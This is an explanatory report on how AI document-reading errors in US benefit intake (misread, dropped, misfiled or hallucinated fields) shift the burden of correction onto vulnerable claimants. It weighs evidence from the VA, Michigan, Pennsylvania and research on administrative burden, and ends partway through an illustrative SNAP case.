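# How Errors in AI Document Intake Shift Administrative Burden onto Vulnerable Claimants

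## How software reads a benefit claim, and what administrative burden means

People who claim a public benefit usually have to prove what they say about their income, household or health. They send the agency application forms, pay stubs, leases, identity cards and medical records, which the agency turns into entries in a case record. Document intake, which some call AI preprocessing, covers the steps before a decision in which software sorts, reads or summarises what a claimant sends, or extracts information from it. A wrong entry at this stage can lead an agency to refuse someone who qualifies or to pay someone too much, and a person then has to notice the mistake and get it corrected. Scholars of public administration use the term administrative burden for the demands that dealing with the state places on a person. Much of the debate about automated intake is over whether it reduces this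 burden or shifts more of it onto claimants, who are often poor, ill or out of work.

Several American programmes recur in the evidence. SNAP (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program), still often called food stamps, gives low-income households money for groceries. Medicaid, which the federal government and the states run together, is public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. TANF (Temporary Assistance for Needy Families) pays cash aid to poor families with children and usually requires the parents to work or prepare for work. Unemployment insurance replaces part of the wages of people who have lost their jobs, under rules that vary by state. Veterans' benefits are payments and services for former members of the armed forces, including compensation for injuries and illnesses from their service.

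American agencies will soon handle more benefit paperwork, because in 2027 Medicaid and SNAP will have stricter work requirements and more frequent recertification, in which recipients prove again that they are eligible. Axios reported in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that states are giving some of this work to AI. New Hampshire, for instance, is working with Google's Gemini on how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim.

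### From upload to case record

Suppose a warehouse worker applies for SNAP. She has to document her income, so she photographs four pay stubs with her phone. Nearly a third of Americans who earn under $30,000 have no internet access except a phone, according to *Document extraction to accelerate application processing* (2025), by the Public Benefits Studio at the federal General Services Administration. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the Studio built a prototype intake tool and tested it on the kinds of files agencies receive, such as PDF downloads, screenshots, and phone photos of clean and crumpled paper. Other claimants mail their forms, and the agency scans them. The State of Michigan's *Revolutionizing Smart Benefit Systems* (2024) describes a system that reads applications and renewals by machine however they arrive.

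The software first rotates, straightens and cleans the image. It then sorts the page by type, because a pay stub and a lease hold different information in different places. The Studio's prototype did this by looking for keywords and their positions on the page. In testing, it correctly classified 99 percent of W-2s (an employer's yearly wage statement) and all 1099s (a statement of other income). Those are standard federal forms, whereas a full SNAP packet is more varied, with 32 document types in a typical one by the vendor Hyperscience's count.

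The software next reads the document and then extracts the fields the agency needs. A field is one item of information, such as a gross wage, a date or a name. Extraction is separate from reading because a pay stub may carry six or seven dollar amounts, only one of which is the gross pay for the period. The software then matches the document to a person and a case, typically by name, date of birth or case number, and compares the items received with the programme's list of requirements. If the software finds an item missing, the agency may send the claimant a request for it.

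The extracted fields go to a caseworker or to a rules engine, software that applies the eligibility rules to them. In the Studio's prototype, the worker saw editable fields beside the image of the document and could correct them before exporting the data. Carl Wright, a vice president at Hyperscience, writes that in Missouri software extracts data from paper forms while trained staff make every final eligibility decision. The newest tools do more than extract fields. In *The Future of Government Services in an AI-Powered World*, Code for America, a non-profit that helps governments build such services, proposes models that read an entire case history and give the caseworker a summary with possible problems flagged. It acknowledges that these models sometimes produce plausible information that is wrong. Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026)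 reports that Michigan also uses AI at the end of the process, to check SNAP cases before payment for mistakes that would raise its payment error rate. That rate is the federal measure of dollars overpaid or underpaid.

Each step uses the output of the previous one. If the sorter mistakes a pay stub for a bank statement, the extractor looks for an account balance, and the completeness check marks the worker's proof of income as missing.

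### Reading characters and reading pages

The older way to read a page is optical character recognition, or OCR. An OCR system finds the blocks of text, splits them into lines, and matches the shapes in each line to characters. It returns the text with the position of every word, and another program then uses rules or templates to pick out the fields. Most OCR mistakes are recognizable as misread characters, such as an 8 for a smudged 3 or "Garcla" for "Garcia".

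Vision-language models take in an image and a written instruction, and generate text in small pieces called tokens. A single model can therefore turn a photograph directly into a list of filled fields. The model chooses each token based on what the image shows and what usually follows the text so far. This knowledge of ordinary language lets it recover a blurred word that OCR could not read, but can also lead it to add a word that nobody wrote.

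*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language models with traditional systems on 175 microfilmed pages, mostly typewritten, from the Uruguayan dictatorship. It measured the character error rate, which is the number of single-character edits needed to correct a transcription, as a share of the characters in the true text. On the median page, the best vision-language model had an error rate of 1.72 percent and the best traditional system 5.74 percent. But that same vision-language model averaged 11.17 percent, compared with 10.23 percent for the traditional system, because it was nearly perfect on most pages and went badly wrong on a few. Another vision-language model had the lowest average, 8.87 percent. Old microfilm is harder to read than most pay stubs, and the researchers tested only models that they could run on their own machines, so the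 rates don't carry over to a benefit office. The pattern is still a useful warning, since an agency that looks only at typical performance would miss the pages that a system reads badly.

### How intake fails

A misread field has the wrong value in the case record. If the worker's stub shows gross pay of $1,240 and the software records $7,240, that one wrong digit makes her household appear far too well off for SNAP. Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, studied a system now in government use in Bangladesh. In one sample, it got 12 record numbers wrong, 11 of them because of a single digit. A field can also be misread when the software reads every character correctly but mistakes the year-to-date total for one fortnight's pay.

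An omitted field is information the claimant sent that never reaches the record. It may be a single value, a page or a whole document. For example, if a mother uploads a two-page childcare bill and the software keeps only the first page, the cost on the second page doesn't count as a deduction. Gardella and colleagues found that some models skipped text at the start, middle or end of a page. Others started correctly but then kept repeating the same tokens, often at long rows of dots, which are common on official forms.

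Misfiling puts a good document in the wrong place. A doctor's letter is filed under "general correspondence" and the case shows no medical evidence, or a father's pension statement goes into the file of a son with the same name. The second mistake makes both men's records wrong. Studies of reading accuracy test how well software reads a given page, so they don't measure misfiling. Hyperscience says its product attaches every document to the right case, but that is the vendor's own claim.

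The last kind of failure is an invented value. For example, if a thumb covers the pay date in the photograph, the model may enter a date two weeks after the previous one. Gardella and colleagues call this a hallucination, meaning text that reads plausibly but is unsupported or contradicted by the image. They told the models to mark unreadable text as illegible and to invent nothing, but most of the models they show wrote words for a patch that contained no readable text, and different models wrote different words. Some also added names to clearly legible lists and replaced one person or country with another.

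Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, attributes part of the problem to how developers word the request. A prompt that names a field and asks for its value pushes the model to fill in that field, even when the document has no such value. Kumar suggests running a second request, in which the model lists whatever values it can find on the page, and distrusting any field that appears only when the prompt names it. Training also helps. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, built a test from blurred and partly covered identity cards, receipts and prescriptions, and trained a small model to leave a space where a character was unrecognisable. It beat GPT-4o, then a leading model, by about 28 percentage points on their measure of accuracy without hallucination. Both models are now old, but Gardella and colleagues saw the same behaviour in models from 2026.

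Kumar considers a silently wrong value more dangerous than a visibly missing one. That is probably true for an invoice, where an empty box prompts somebody to look. But in a benefit claim, an empty box can lead to a demand for documents by a deadline, and then to a procedural denial, which is a refusal or closure for missing paperwork rather than for failing the eligibility rules. *How to Streamline Verification of Eligibility for Medicaid and SNAP*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, notes that eligible people can lose benefits because the agency "didn't properly process their documents".

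### Confidence scores

To decide which readings a person should check, most systems give each field a confidence score, the software's own estimate of how likely the reading is to be right. The agency accepts fields that score at or above a threshold and sends the rest to staff. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), developers choose this threshold, λ, using a calibration set, a collection of documents with known answers. They choose it so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate among accepted fields stays within a budget α. An agency might set α at 1 percent and δ at 5 percent, for at least a 95 percent chance that no more than 1 percent of accepted fields are wrong. The guarantee holds only to the extent that new documents resemble those in the calibration set.

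How well this works depends on where the score comes from. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct field scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Kumar tested GPT-4o on invoices, where it got about a quarter of the fields wrong. Scoring each field by the average probability the model gave its own tokens achieved 0.705 on this measure, and asking the model how sure it was achieved 0.692. A model can assign a high probability to a garbled word it has copied. When Kumar combined these signals with outside evidence, such as image sharpness, a separate OCR reading and the second request described above, the result rose to 0.928.

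Munim and colleagues got 0.92 to 0.97 using only the lowest probability that their model gave to any token in a field. Their model had trained on tens of thousands of pages of the same kind, which may explain part of the gap. In their system, staff check every page, and how thoroughly they check depends on the score. With a threshold of 0.99, 52.8 percent of index pages went to a quick check, and 99.3 percent of those were entirely correct (all but 19 of 2,702). But in 5 of the 15 test villages, fewer than 99 percent of the quick-check pages were correct. A looser threshold that had just reached 99 percent on one set of villages fell to 98.7 percent on the next. A state that calibrates its system on typed pay stubs from large employers should expect a similar drop in accuracy, possibly a larger one, when handwritten stubs from small employers arrive.

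Scores also have a blind spot. They rate the readings that exist, and a page that the software dropped has no reading to rate.

### Why field accuracy misleads

Vendors and researchers usually report accuracy per field or per character. A claimant needs her whole claim to be right. If a claim has *n* fields, the software reads each correctly with probability *p*, and errors are independent of one another, then the chance of a claim with no errors is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. For 30 fields at 99 percent:

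0.99^30 ≈ 0.74

About one claim in four contains at least one error. If the software reads each field with 95 percent accuracy, only 21 percent of claims are error-free, and at 99.9 percent accuracy, 97 percent are. For 99 claims in 100 to be error-free, the software could misread no more than about one field in 3,000.

The land records allow a small check on the formula, because each index page has two content fields. The model got the record number right on 95.0 percent of pages and the complete list of plots right on 90.9 percent. If errors in the two fields were independent, 86.4 percent of pages would be fully correct. The actual figure was 86.8 percent, so the errors were close to independent.

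Errors in a claim's thirty fields, drawn from a dozen documents, may well not be independent, since a dark photograph or difficult handwriting spoils several fields together. With 99 percent accuracy per field, the share of claims without errors could be anywhere from 70 percent, if no two errors ever fall on the same claim, to 99 percent, if they always fall together. In 10,000 claims, 3,000 of the 300,000 fields would be wrong. Independent errors would affect about 2,600 claimants, while completely clustered errors would affect 100 and make all 30 of their fields wrong. Clustering therefore raises the share of error-free claims but is much worse for the claimants it affects, particularly if they are the same people at each renewal.

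Some of these errors are harmless. A misspelt street name rarely changes a decision, and a gross wage that is off by three dollars usually changes the benefit little or not at all. Field accuracy counts these errors the same as a wage that is off by $6,000. It can also hide poor performance on hard documents by averaging them with easy ones. Hyperscience advertises accuracy above 90 percent on a difficult pay stub, against 60 percent for older tools. If that is a rate per field, a stub with six fields would be read without error about 53 percent of the time (0.9^6), compared with about 5 percent for the older tools. Somebody would still have to correct nearly half of these stubs.

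### The three costs of dealing with the state

The theory of administrative burden addresses what that correction demands of a claimant. In *Administrative Burden*, Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014) started from an earlier definition, a person's experience of policy implementation as onerous, and divided it into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs come from following the rules, such as filling in forms, supplying documents and attending interviews. Psychological costs include the stigma of an unpopular programme, the loss of autonomy, and the stress of not knowing what will happen.

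An intake error can impose all of them. The warehouse worker whose pay stub went missing gets a letter saying she hasn't proved her income. She has to work out what the agency thinks is missing, send the stub again, perhaps after asking her employer for a new copy, and wait without knowing whether she'll have money for groceries.

Moynihan and colleagues accept that some burdens are legitimate. A means-tested programme has to tell eligible people from ineligible ones, and asking for proof can serve that purpose. They therefore distinguish burden from red tape, a term researchers generally reserve for rules with no legitimate function. They also argue that how much burden there is, and how it is divided between the citizen and the state, is often a deliberate political choice. Their main case is Medicaid in Wisconsin. Under Governor Tommy Thompson, the state told its staff to look for verification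 themselves before denying a claimant who couldn't supply it. Under Governor Jim Doyle, it kept people enrolled while they made a good-faith effort to find their documents. Governor Scott Walker's administration then planned a processing fee for renewals.

Herd and Moynihan (2018) explain in *Administrative Burden* that a state can reduce the burden on claimants by dropping a requirement or by doing the work itself, for example by having eligibility workers search government databases instead of asking people for papers. Automated intake could shift work toward the state or toward claimants. It reduces typing for staff, but it may leave claimants with a burden of correction, the work of finding, proving and reversing an agency's error.

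The evidence that these costs keep people out of benefit programs is strongest for compliance costs. In one survey that Moynihan and colleagues cite, 40 percent of SNAP non-participants pointed to the paperwork, and 37 percent to the difficulty of finding time around work or family. They also report that take-up, the share of eligible people who receive a benefit, is close to 100 percent for Social Security pensions, about two-thirds for SNAP, 50 to 70 percent for Medicaid, 42 to 52 percent for TANF and 30 to 60 percent for unemployment insurance. Those estimates are well over a decade old, and burden is one of several reasons for the gaps. There is less evidence that psychological costs reduce take-up, and letters designed to reduce the stigma of a tax credit for low earners had no effect on claims.

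### Why the same demand costs some people more

In *Human Capital and Administrative Burden*, Christensen, Aarøe and colleagues (2019) distinguish what the state does from what a person experiences. The same request for a pay stub can take minutes for someone with a scanner, a payroll website and a free lunch hour, but days for someone whose employer pays late and keeps poor records.

Their explanation centres on executive functions, the mental abilities people use to plan, keep to a task and control their impulses. Poverty, illness and old age all make a person more likely to need the state's help, and all tend to weaken these abilities. Christensen and colleagues call this a catch-22. In one experiment they cite, low-income participants did worse on cognitive tests after imagining a large car-repair bill. Indian sugarcane farmers did better just after the harvest, when they had money, than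 just before it. Pain and depression have similar effects, and between 10 and 20 percent of people over 65 have mild cognitive impairment. People with weaker executive functions also make more mistakes on a task and are less likely to catch them. This suggests that they would struggle to spot a wrong figure in an official notice, though that is an inference. The article is theoretical, and when it appeared, nobody had measured executive functions directly in people dealing with an agency.

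Some economists have defended hassle as a way to sort applicants. They argue that people weigh the trouble of applying against the value of the benefit, so those who need it least drop out first and the money goes further. Christensen and colleagues find mixed evidence for this, and several of their examples contradict it. When the Social Security Administration closed field offices, applications from eligible people fell, most of all among those with moderately severe disabilities, less education and low incomes. The agency's statistics don't distinguish people who can't manage the process from people who don't need the money, so the sorting argument is hard to rely on without knowing who dropped out.

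Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023), in *Administrative Burdens and Inequality in Policy Implementation*, add more ordinary resources to the list: education, familiarity with bureaucracy, flexible working hours, a reliable phone and internet connection, and someone to ask. A person who reads poorly, or reads little English, may not realize from a letter that anything has gone wrong. The paper also describes a Medicaid renewal in Tennessee that ran only by post, with a 49-page form. Almost 250,000 children lost coverage, most because the form came back late, incomplete or not at all. Poor families move often, and many of the forms probably never reached them.

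These costs add up because a family that needs SNAP often needs Medicaid and help with childcare too, and each programme has its own forms and renewal dates. Low-income Americans also wait twelve minutes longer for services on average, and high-income Black Americans wait as long as low-income people do, according to time-use research by Stephen Holt and Katie Vinopal that Moynihan cites.

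## The view that automated reading lightens the burden

People who favour automated intake point to the delays of manual processing. A claimant's papers wait in a queue until a clerk opens them, reads them and types the figures into another system. Meanwhile she may be short of food or medicine, and she can lose the benefit if the review is slow. Manatt's *Leaning Into Advanced Technologies to Support State Implementation* (2025), an article from a consultancy, argues that manual data entry and slow document review "trigger denials or terminations" in Medicaid. Benefit agencies, officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), some civic technology groups and software vendors all make versions of this case.

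Supporters of automated reading add that clerks make mistakes too. The VA has missed its 98 percent accuracy target for more than a decade. The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military, reports that accuracy was close to 97 percent until the spring of 2022, then dropped around the time the agency hired 10,000 new employees. Some observers blame the drop on new employees who still needed training. If they are right, hiring more clerks instead of using software would also cause errors until the new clerks were trained.

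Software that does the typing should also leave staff more time for difficult cases. California caseworkers piloted an AI form-filling assistant from Nava, a company that builds government software, and the non-profit Amplifi. Early feedback suggested that it helped them connect "more efficiently and meaningfully" with clients, according to Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers' service delivery* (2026). Vendors also make this argument. *Why investing in social services technology means investing in caseworkers* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary by David Turner of Equifax, which sells income data to states, presents reliable automation as an investment in staff.

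Code for America's more ambitious idea is to let the documents serve as the application. A claimant would upload a pay stub and a lease, and the software would extract what it could and ask only about what was missing or unclear. She would no longer have to fill in a form and then prove every line of it. That would remove a compliance burden, whereas most current tools only help an agency process the same paperwork faster.

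### The VA's faster claims

The Department of Veterans Affairs' average time to process a disability claim fell from 141.5 days in January 2025 to 80.7 days by the spring of 2026, MeriTalk reports. The department's *Veterans First* page now puts the fall at 46 percent, which would mean about 76 days, and reports a record 3.11 million compensation claims processed in fiscal year 2026. The processing time for survivors' pension claims, which come from the families of dead veterans, fell from 173 days to 73, according to GovCIO's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*.

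Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, gave automation much of the credit at a House hearing in April 2026. The VA's main tool, Automated Decision Support, searches a veteran's file and federal records and compiles the relevant evidence for a claims processor. For a Navy veteran, it might check whether he served within 12 nautical miles of a qualifying area. Other automated systems fetch medical records from private doctors once the veteran has signed a release, so the VA now does work that used to fall on him.

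Paul Shute, a former director of benefits automation at the VA, told The War Horse that about 86 percent of a claim's pending time went to gathering evidence, understanding it and then giving the veteran a decision. The decision itself is one of the quickest parts. Eighty-six percent of 141 days is about 121 days. Halving that would shorten the wait by about 60 days, so automation could in principle account for the entire fall from 141 days to 81.

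Whether it did is much less clear. Some of those 121 days are spent waiting for a hospital to send records or a doctor to examine the veteran, and faster reading software shortens neither wait. The Veterans of Foreign Wars (VFW, 2026) testified that the recent bottlenecks were almost entirely in claim development, evidence gathering and examinations. Staff were also working longer. The VA raised mandatory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month in 2025, and required it from May until October and again from December. The average had fallen only to 131.8 days by 21 June, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA processes more than 2M disability claims in record time* (2025), so most of the improvement came after the overtime began.

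Representative Mark Takano, the senior Democrat on the committee, offered another explanation. He said the VA had forecast in 2022 that claims would surge and then subside after that year's PACT Act extended benefits to veterans exposed to burn pits and other toxic hazards. The main tool also predates the decline, though the VA has since extended it to more than 170 diagnostic codes. Automation probably helped, but the published averages can't separate its effect from those of overtime, earlier hiring and a passing surge.

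### Michigan's form reader

Michigan's smaller project began in June 2023 and automates the reviews that SNAP households complete partway through their benefit period. According to the State of Michigan, 51 percent of applications and reviews arrived through an online portal and 49 percent as handwritten forms in the mail. In the portal, people see the information already on file and answer yes-or-no questions about what has changed. Staff scan the paper forms, and Google's Document AI reads the handwriting and sends the data to the system caseworkers use for reviews.

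A set of rules then checks each form for changes in the household's circumstances, and only forms that show no change go on to automation. The system also compares the answers with outside records, such as Social Security data, and alerts a specialist when it finds an unreported change. Even for the no-change forms, a specialist reviews the result and certifies the benefit.

Limiting automation to no-change forms also limits the harm from a misread field. If the software wrongly flags a change, a specialist processes the form by hand, as before. If it misses a real change, and the specialist does too, the household keeps its current benefit, which will be too low if its income has fallen and too high if its income has risen. Neither mistake ends anyone's benefits by itself. A lost form still could, because it looks to the agency like one the household never sent.

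Before the project, a specialist needed about 20 minutes for each review. Full automation saved more than 10 of those minutes, and partial automation saved about 5. Michigan put the total savings at 3,390 hours, or a little over four full-time jobs. At 5 to 10 minutes saved per review, that represents roughly 20,000 to 40,000 reviews. The state was then rechecking eligibility after the pandemic and had more than 3 million renewals to process in a single year, so the project relieved only a small part of the workload.

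The state also launched an online tracker, which shows residents whether an application is approved, denied or pending, which documents or interviews are outstanding, and roughly when to expect a decision. About 17,800 people a day used it in its first month. The help desk received 14 percent fewer calls about benefit status that month, which the state says saved 985 hours of work. The tracker may help claimants more than the faster reviews do, since not knowing is part of the psychological burden of applying. But an agency could show people their status without automated reading. The one-month drop in calls could also have other causes, and all these figures come from the state's own entry for an award.

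### Catching a bad photograph early

Pennsylvania's intake software is a better example of a tool that helps claimants directly. It checks each document as the claimant uploads it and warns her if the image is blurred or the document seems to be the wrong kind. She can correct the problem immediately, when otherwise she might learn of it from a letter weeks later. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Launches New Tools to Improve Customer Experience* reports on a two-month pilot that began in October 2025. The tool scanned about 12,000 documents and flagged a quarter of them. Illegible or incorrect documents fell by 80 percent, and staff saved more than 700 hours, or about 14 minutes for every document flagged.

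Nava PBC helped build the Pennsylvania tool in six weeks and has since adapted it for Maryland, where the pilot was due to expand statewide by December 2026. Nava says the Maryland version catches upload errors earlier, can speed up SNAP decisions and can reduce manual review, but these are a vendor's claims about its own product. People can opt out of the check or submit a flagged document anyway, according to *Six Weeks to Launch*, a Civic Tech Chat podcast episode that Nava sponsored. Without that option, a false alarm could stop someone from sending valid proof.

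A randomised trial gives some idea of what easier uploading can achieve, although it didn't test AI. The federal Office of Evaluation Sciences studied a document uploader that Code for America had redesigned for phones, with no password required. Between September and December 2023, 33,574 online SNAP applicants received either basic text reminders or reminders that encouraged them to use the new uploader. The second group had fewer denials for incomplete information but was no more likely to be enrolled. The test was weak because most applicants got only two of the seven planned messages, and fewer than a third of those encouraged to use the uploader did so. Still, it shows that an agency can reduce procedural denials without getting benefits to more people, perhaps because some applicants would have failed at a later step.

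### How far the states have gone

By late 2026, adoption was growing but patchy. Manatt reported in 2025 that Utah, Florida and Texas already used AI for document intake. Between January and March 2026, Tolbert, Diana and colleagues surveyed the 43 Medicaid programmes that must introduce work requirements (*An Early Look at Policy Decisions*, 2026). Six (Arkansas, California, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Oklahoma) planned to use AI for these requirements, five of them to process documents. Another 21 hadn't decided. In SNAP, Nevada and West Virginia have bought software that looks for errors in existing cases rather than reading documents. SAS, which sells the software, says it helped Nevada find $130,000 a month in overpayments (Blake, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*).

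The main push came from the 2025 federal budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. From January 2027, most adults in the expanded part of Medicaid must show 80 hours a month of work or other approved activity, or prove that they are exempt, when they apply and at least every six months afterwards. State officials told Tolbert and colleagues that existing databases might confirm compliance or exemption for 60 to 80 percent of current enrollees who are subject to the rule. If the rule applied to everyone in the expansion group, about 20 million people, between 4 and 8 million might need some other proof twice a year. Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal Medicaid agency, is reluctant to take people's word instead. "Documentation is critical", he said in KFF Health News' *States Rush To Figure Out How To Enforce Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements*.

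For SNAP, the same law will require most states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more to pay part of the cost of benefits, which gives them a financial reason to buy products marketed as reducing errors. Many states were already struggling to keep up with applications and renewals, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *A Guide to Reducing Coverage Losses*. Yet only nine of the states that Tolbert and colleagues surveyed planned to hire more eligibility workers. The deadline also left little time to choose new vendors, so 30 states planned to rely on existing ones, most often Deloitte. Officials worried that many of the new products were untested.

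So agencies are adopting these tools mostly to cope with paperwork that the law is adding. Each document may take less effort, even as claimants have to send more of them.

### What the figures leave out

Agencies can easily count days, staff minutes and phone calls, but these figures don't measure how many eligible people an agency refused, or how many hours claimants spent finding documents and correcting mistakes. A veteran wrongly refused on day 81 counts the same in the VA's average as one correctly approved that day. Michigan doesn't report how often its software misread a form, and Pennsylvania doesn't report how many of its warnings were false.

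The VA publishes accuracy rates, and officials said at the April hearing that accuracy had risen to 94 percent while claims got faster. That rate counts each medical issue separately. The VA got 83 percent of whole claims right, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*. The gap is what you would expect if a typical claim had three issues and errors were independent (0.94³ ≈ 0.83). Officials prefer the issue-based rate because it helps them find where mistakes occur, which is reasonable for managing the work, but neither rate measures how many of the errors were wrongful denials. Devlin also said that the appeal rate had held steady at around 11 percent, which is mildly reassuring but leaves out anyone who was wrongly refused and didn't appeal.

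### The reply that a person still decides

Supporters answer worries about wrongful denials by pointing to the caseworker. Devlin told the hearing that the VA's automation "will not deny a claim", and her colleague Sandra Flint said that a processor who finds something missing can get it. Michigan's specialists certify every automated review. Nava keeps eligibility rules out of its tool, and Manatt argues that AI should never be the sole basis for denying or ending Medicaid coverage. Code for America would also test systems on cases with known answers and compare results across groups. Its chief executive, Amanda Renteria, told Axios that states should try new tools in small counties first and watch for sharp drops in eligibility.

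This is a good answer to the fear that a machine will refuse people on its own. It is less convincing about omitted fields, because a processor can retrieve a missing record only if she realizes it is missing. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports that, according to VA employees, mistakes by the agency's tool can delay or deny benefits even when people make the decisions.

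The reply is also hard to reconcile with the promised savings. Devlin praised the VA's tools for sparing staff a search through thousands of pages, and with Michigan's fully automated reviews, a specialist spends less than half the time she used to. Much of the time saved is time staff once spent reading the originals, which is also how they would notice the software's errors.

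## The view that claimants are left to repair the agency's errors

When staff spend less time on the original documents, the claimant harmed by a mistake is often the person best placed to notice it. She knows what she earns and what she sent, but she usually can't see what the agency recorded, and she has no power to change it. Critics of automated intake object that the agency saves time on checking while claimants have to get its errors corrected.

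Much of the theory behind this objection is Dutch and predates the current tools. Widlak and Peeters (2020), in *Administrative errors and the burden of correction and consequence*, argue that researchers had overlooked errors as a cause of administrative burden. They distinguish the burden of correction from the burden of consequence, which is what the error does to the person, such as cutting off a benefit. A person can bear one without the other. A woman who spots a wrong wage the day the agency records it may fix it with one phone call, which the agency can count, and lose nothing. A man who never learns that a missing rent receipt has lowered his benefit does nothing to correct it and loses money every month, and the agency has no record of the harm.

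These burdens can arise without anyone intending them. Peeters (2020), in *The Political Economy of Administrative Burdens*, sorts burdens by whether they are intended and by whether they come from formal procedure or informal office habits. The renewal fee that Wisconsin planned for Medicaid was deliberate and formal. A clerk who lets faxes pile up creates an unintended, informal burden. Intake errors are hard to classify because the misreading is an accident, while the closure that follows may comply fully with a formal rule to close any case that lacks proof of income by the deadline. That also makes the burden hard to remove, since every part of the office can show that it followed procedure. If a manager learns that the software drops pages and still leaves the closure rule in place, the burden becomes harder to call unintended.

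### How one wrong entry spreads

*The digital cage* (Peeters and Widlak, 2018) examines how information systems can exclude people, using the Dutch civil registry as its case. The registry relies on master data management, in which one organisation keeps the authoritative record of a fact, such as an address, and many others use it. The title adapts the sociologist Max Weber's "iron cage" of rules and procedures. *Dismantling Digital Cages* (Nouws, Janssen and Dobbe, 2022) explains that in a digital cage, databases and algorithms do much of what written rules used to do, and officials have less discretion.

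The best-known victim is a Dutch woman whose car was stolen. The police registered the theft incorrectly. In *The Digital Cage*, a talk on the same research, Widlak (2018) calls her Saskia and describes how the government required her to have the stolen car inspected and fined her when she couldn't, which put her in debt. Nouws and colleagues report that the false entry led to large debts at several public bodies. Nobody had told her about the entry, and she couldn't find out who had made the mistake or which organisation could correct it.

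When one office enters a false fact, other offices treat it as settled, correctly apply their own rules to it, and each send a bill or refusal. None of them can change the original entry, so even an official who believes the woman has to send her somewhere else. Even if the first office corrects the entry, the earlier bills may stand until each office withdraws its own. Widlak adds that the government doesn't know who uses the data it shares, so the office that made the mistake can't warn the others. Every new data link adds decisions that depend on the entry without adding anyone who is allowed to fix it.

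When the data are right, sharing them also spares claimants a lot of trouble, such as having to prove an address again. Automated intake adds the risk that a database will record a guess about a photograph as fact. A caseworker who looks at a blurred pay stub can see that it is blurred. But if the state uses the same wage for Medicaid, the Medicaid worker may see only a figure of $7,240, without the image or the confidence score.

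People do find ways around such failures, but usually only for themselves. *Data Patching* (Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) reports interviews with 41 people in Bangladesh who had difficulty taking a document from one institution to another, often when both institutions had followed their own rules. People paid gatekeepers, obtained the same evidence again or pieced together scattered records. Some of these efforts failed because no institution was responsible for the gap between them. Unlike an official with the authority to fix a rule for everyone, a citizen who fixes her own case leaves the fault in place for the next person. The study recruited only people who had this kind of trouble, so it can't show how common the trouble is. It also concerns valid records that institutions wouldn't accept, which is a different problem from a misread wage.

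### What Israeli claimants described

For *Administrative Burden in Citizen-State Encounters*, Holler and Tarshish (2022) interviewed 20 people who had claimed benefits from Israel's social security agency, the National Insurance Institute. Ten had claimed a disability allowance and ten income support, and all had eventually succeeded. The interviewees repeatedly described waiting, failed communication and errors by the agency, each of which made the others worse.

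Ron, who was 62, called the agency with a question and reached someone who didn't know his case but promised him an answer within 48 hours. When the answer came, he had to explain the problem again and then wait up to another 48 hours. Many of the interviewees wanted to know what was wrong with their own file, which they couldn't learn by reading about the rules. The agency had outsourced its call centres, whose staff often lacked the authority to help. Some business could be done only by fax. Most of the interviewees didn't own a fax machine, and faxing gave them no way to know whether anyone had received their papers.

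Heli, a 47-year-old accountant, took a month to collect her medical documents. She then waited two years for back payments because of one missing document that nobody had mentioned. She found out only because a friend's sister-in-law worked at the agency and looked up her file. Maayan needed about ten months to get final approval, and each time she thought she had finished, the agency seemed to invent another document. Both accounts fit the usual description of compliance costs, but much of Heli's difficulty was learning that there was a problem at all.

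Errors continued after approval. In some months Tina, a disability claimant, received too little or nothing because the agency believed she was earning 20,000 shekels a month. The agency admitted the confusion, but she still had to go in person to correct it. Another claimant got only part of his disability allowance and received the full amount after he claimed again a few years later.

A second study, *That's where the hunt for the correction begins* (Holler, Tarshish and Kaplan, 2024), focused on the errors themselves. In 19 interviews, Israeli benefit recipients described having to identify mistakes and bring them to the agency's attention. The errors cost them money, caused distress and damaged their trust in the system, although some recipients improved their bureaucratic skills. Holler and colleagues treat errors as a distinct source of learning costs and conclude that claimants need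 human contact to resolve errors.

These are small studies of people's own accounts. Holler and Tarshish recruited partly through Facebook groups and advocacy organisations, where people with grievances may be more common. Interviewees also tended to hold the agency responsible even when they had sent incomplete information, so some of the "lost" documents may never have arrived. But the 2022 study left out all eligible people who gave up, and they may have had a worse time. The interviews do show that correcting an error can burden people far more than the error would suggest, and that people start to see a pattern in it. Ron said of the repeated requests, "They simply have this method".

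### One claim, from upload to closure

The SNAP claim below shows where the hours and money go. Its people, dates, hours and amounts are invented, but the legal time limits are real.

Denise is a home care aide with two children. She earns $450 a week and qualifies for $500 a month in SNAP. On 1 April she applies on her phone and uploads her last four weekly pay stubs, each a two-page file. The first page shows the amount paid into her bank account, and the second shows her gross wages. The software keeps only the first page of each stub. She sees a message on the portal that the agency has received four documents.

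On 10 April the completeness check finds no gross wage, and the system mails Denise a request for proof of income, due by 20 April, the usual ten days. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees SNAP, strongly recommends that states hold an application open if the household has had less than ten days since the request for specific missing proof. The Missouri Department of Social Services' *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Manual* tells staff to state what they need, offer help in getting it and allow at least ten days. Denise's letter appears to meet that standard, but it can't mention four missing second pages because nothing in the case record shows that they exist.

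The letter arrives on 14 April, so she has six days left. She calls the next day. The call-centre worker sees four pay stubs listed as received and reasonably suggests that she send them again to be safe. She uploads the same files, and the software drops the same pages again. The deadline passes without anyone contacting her.

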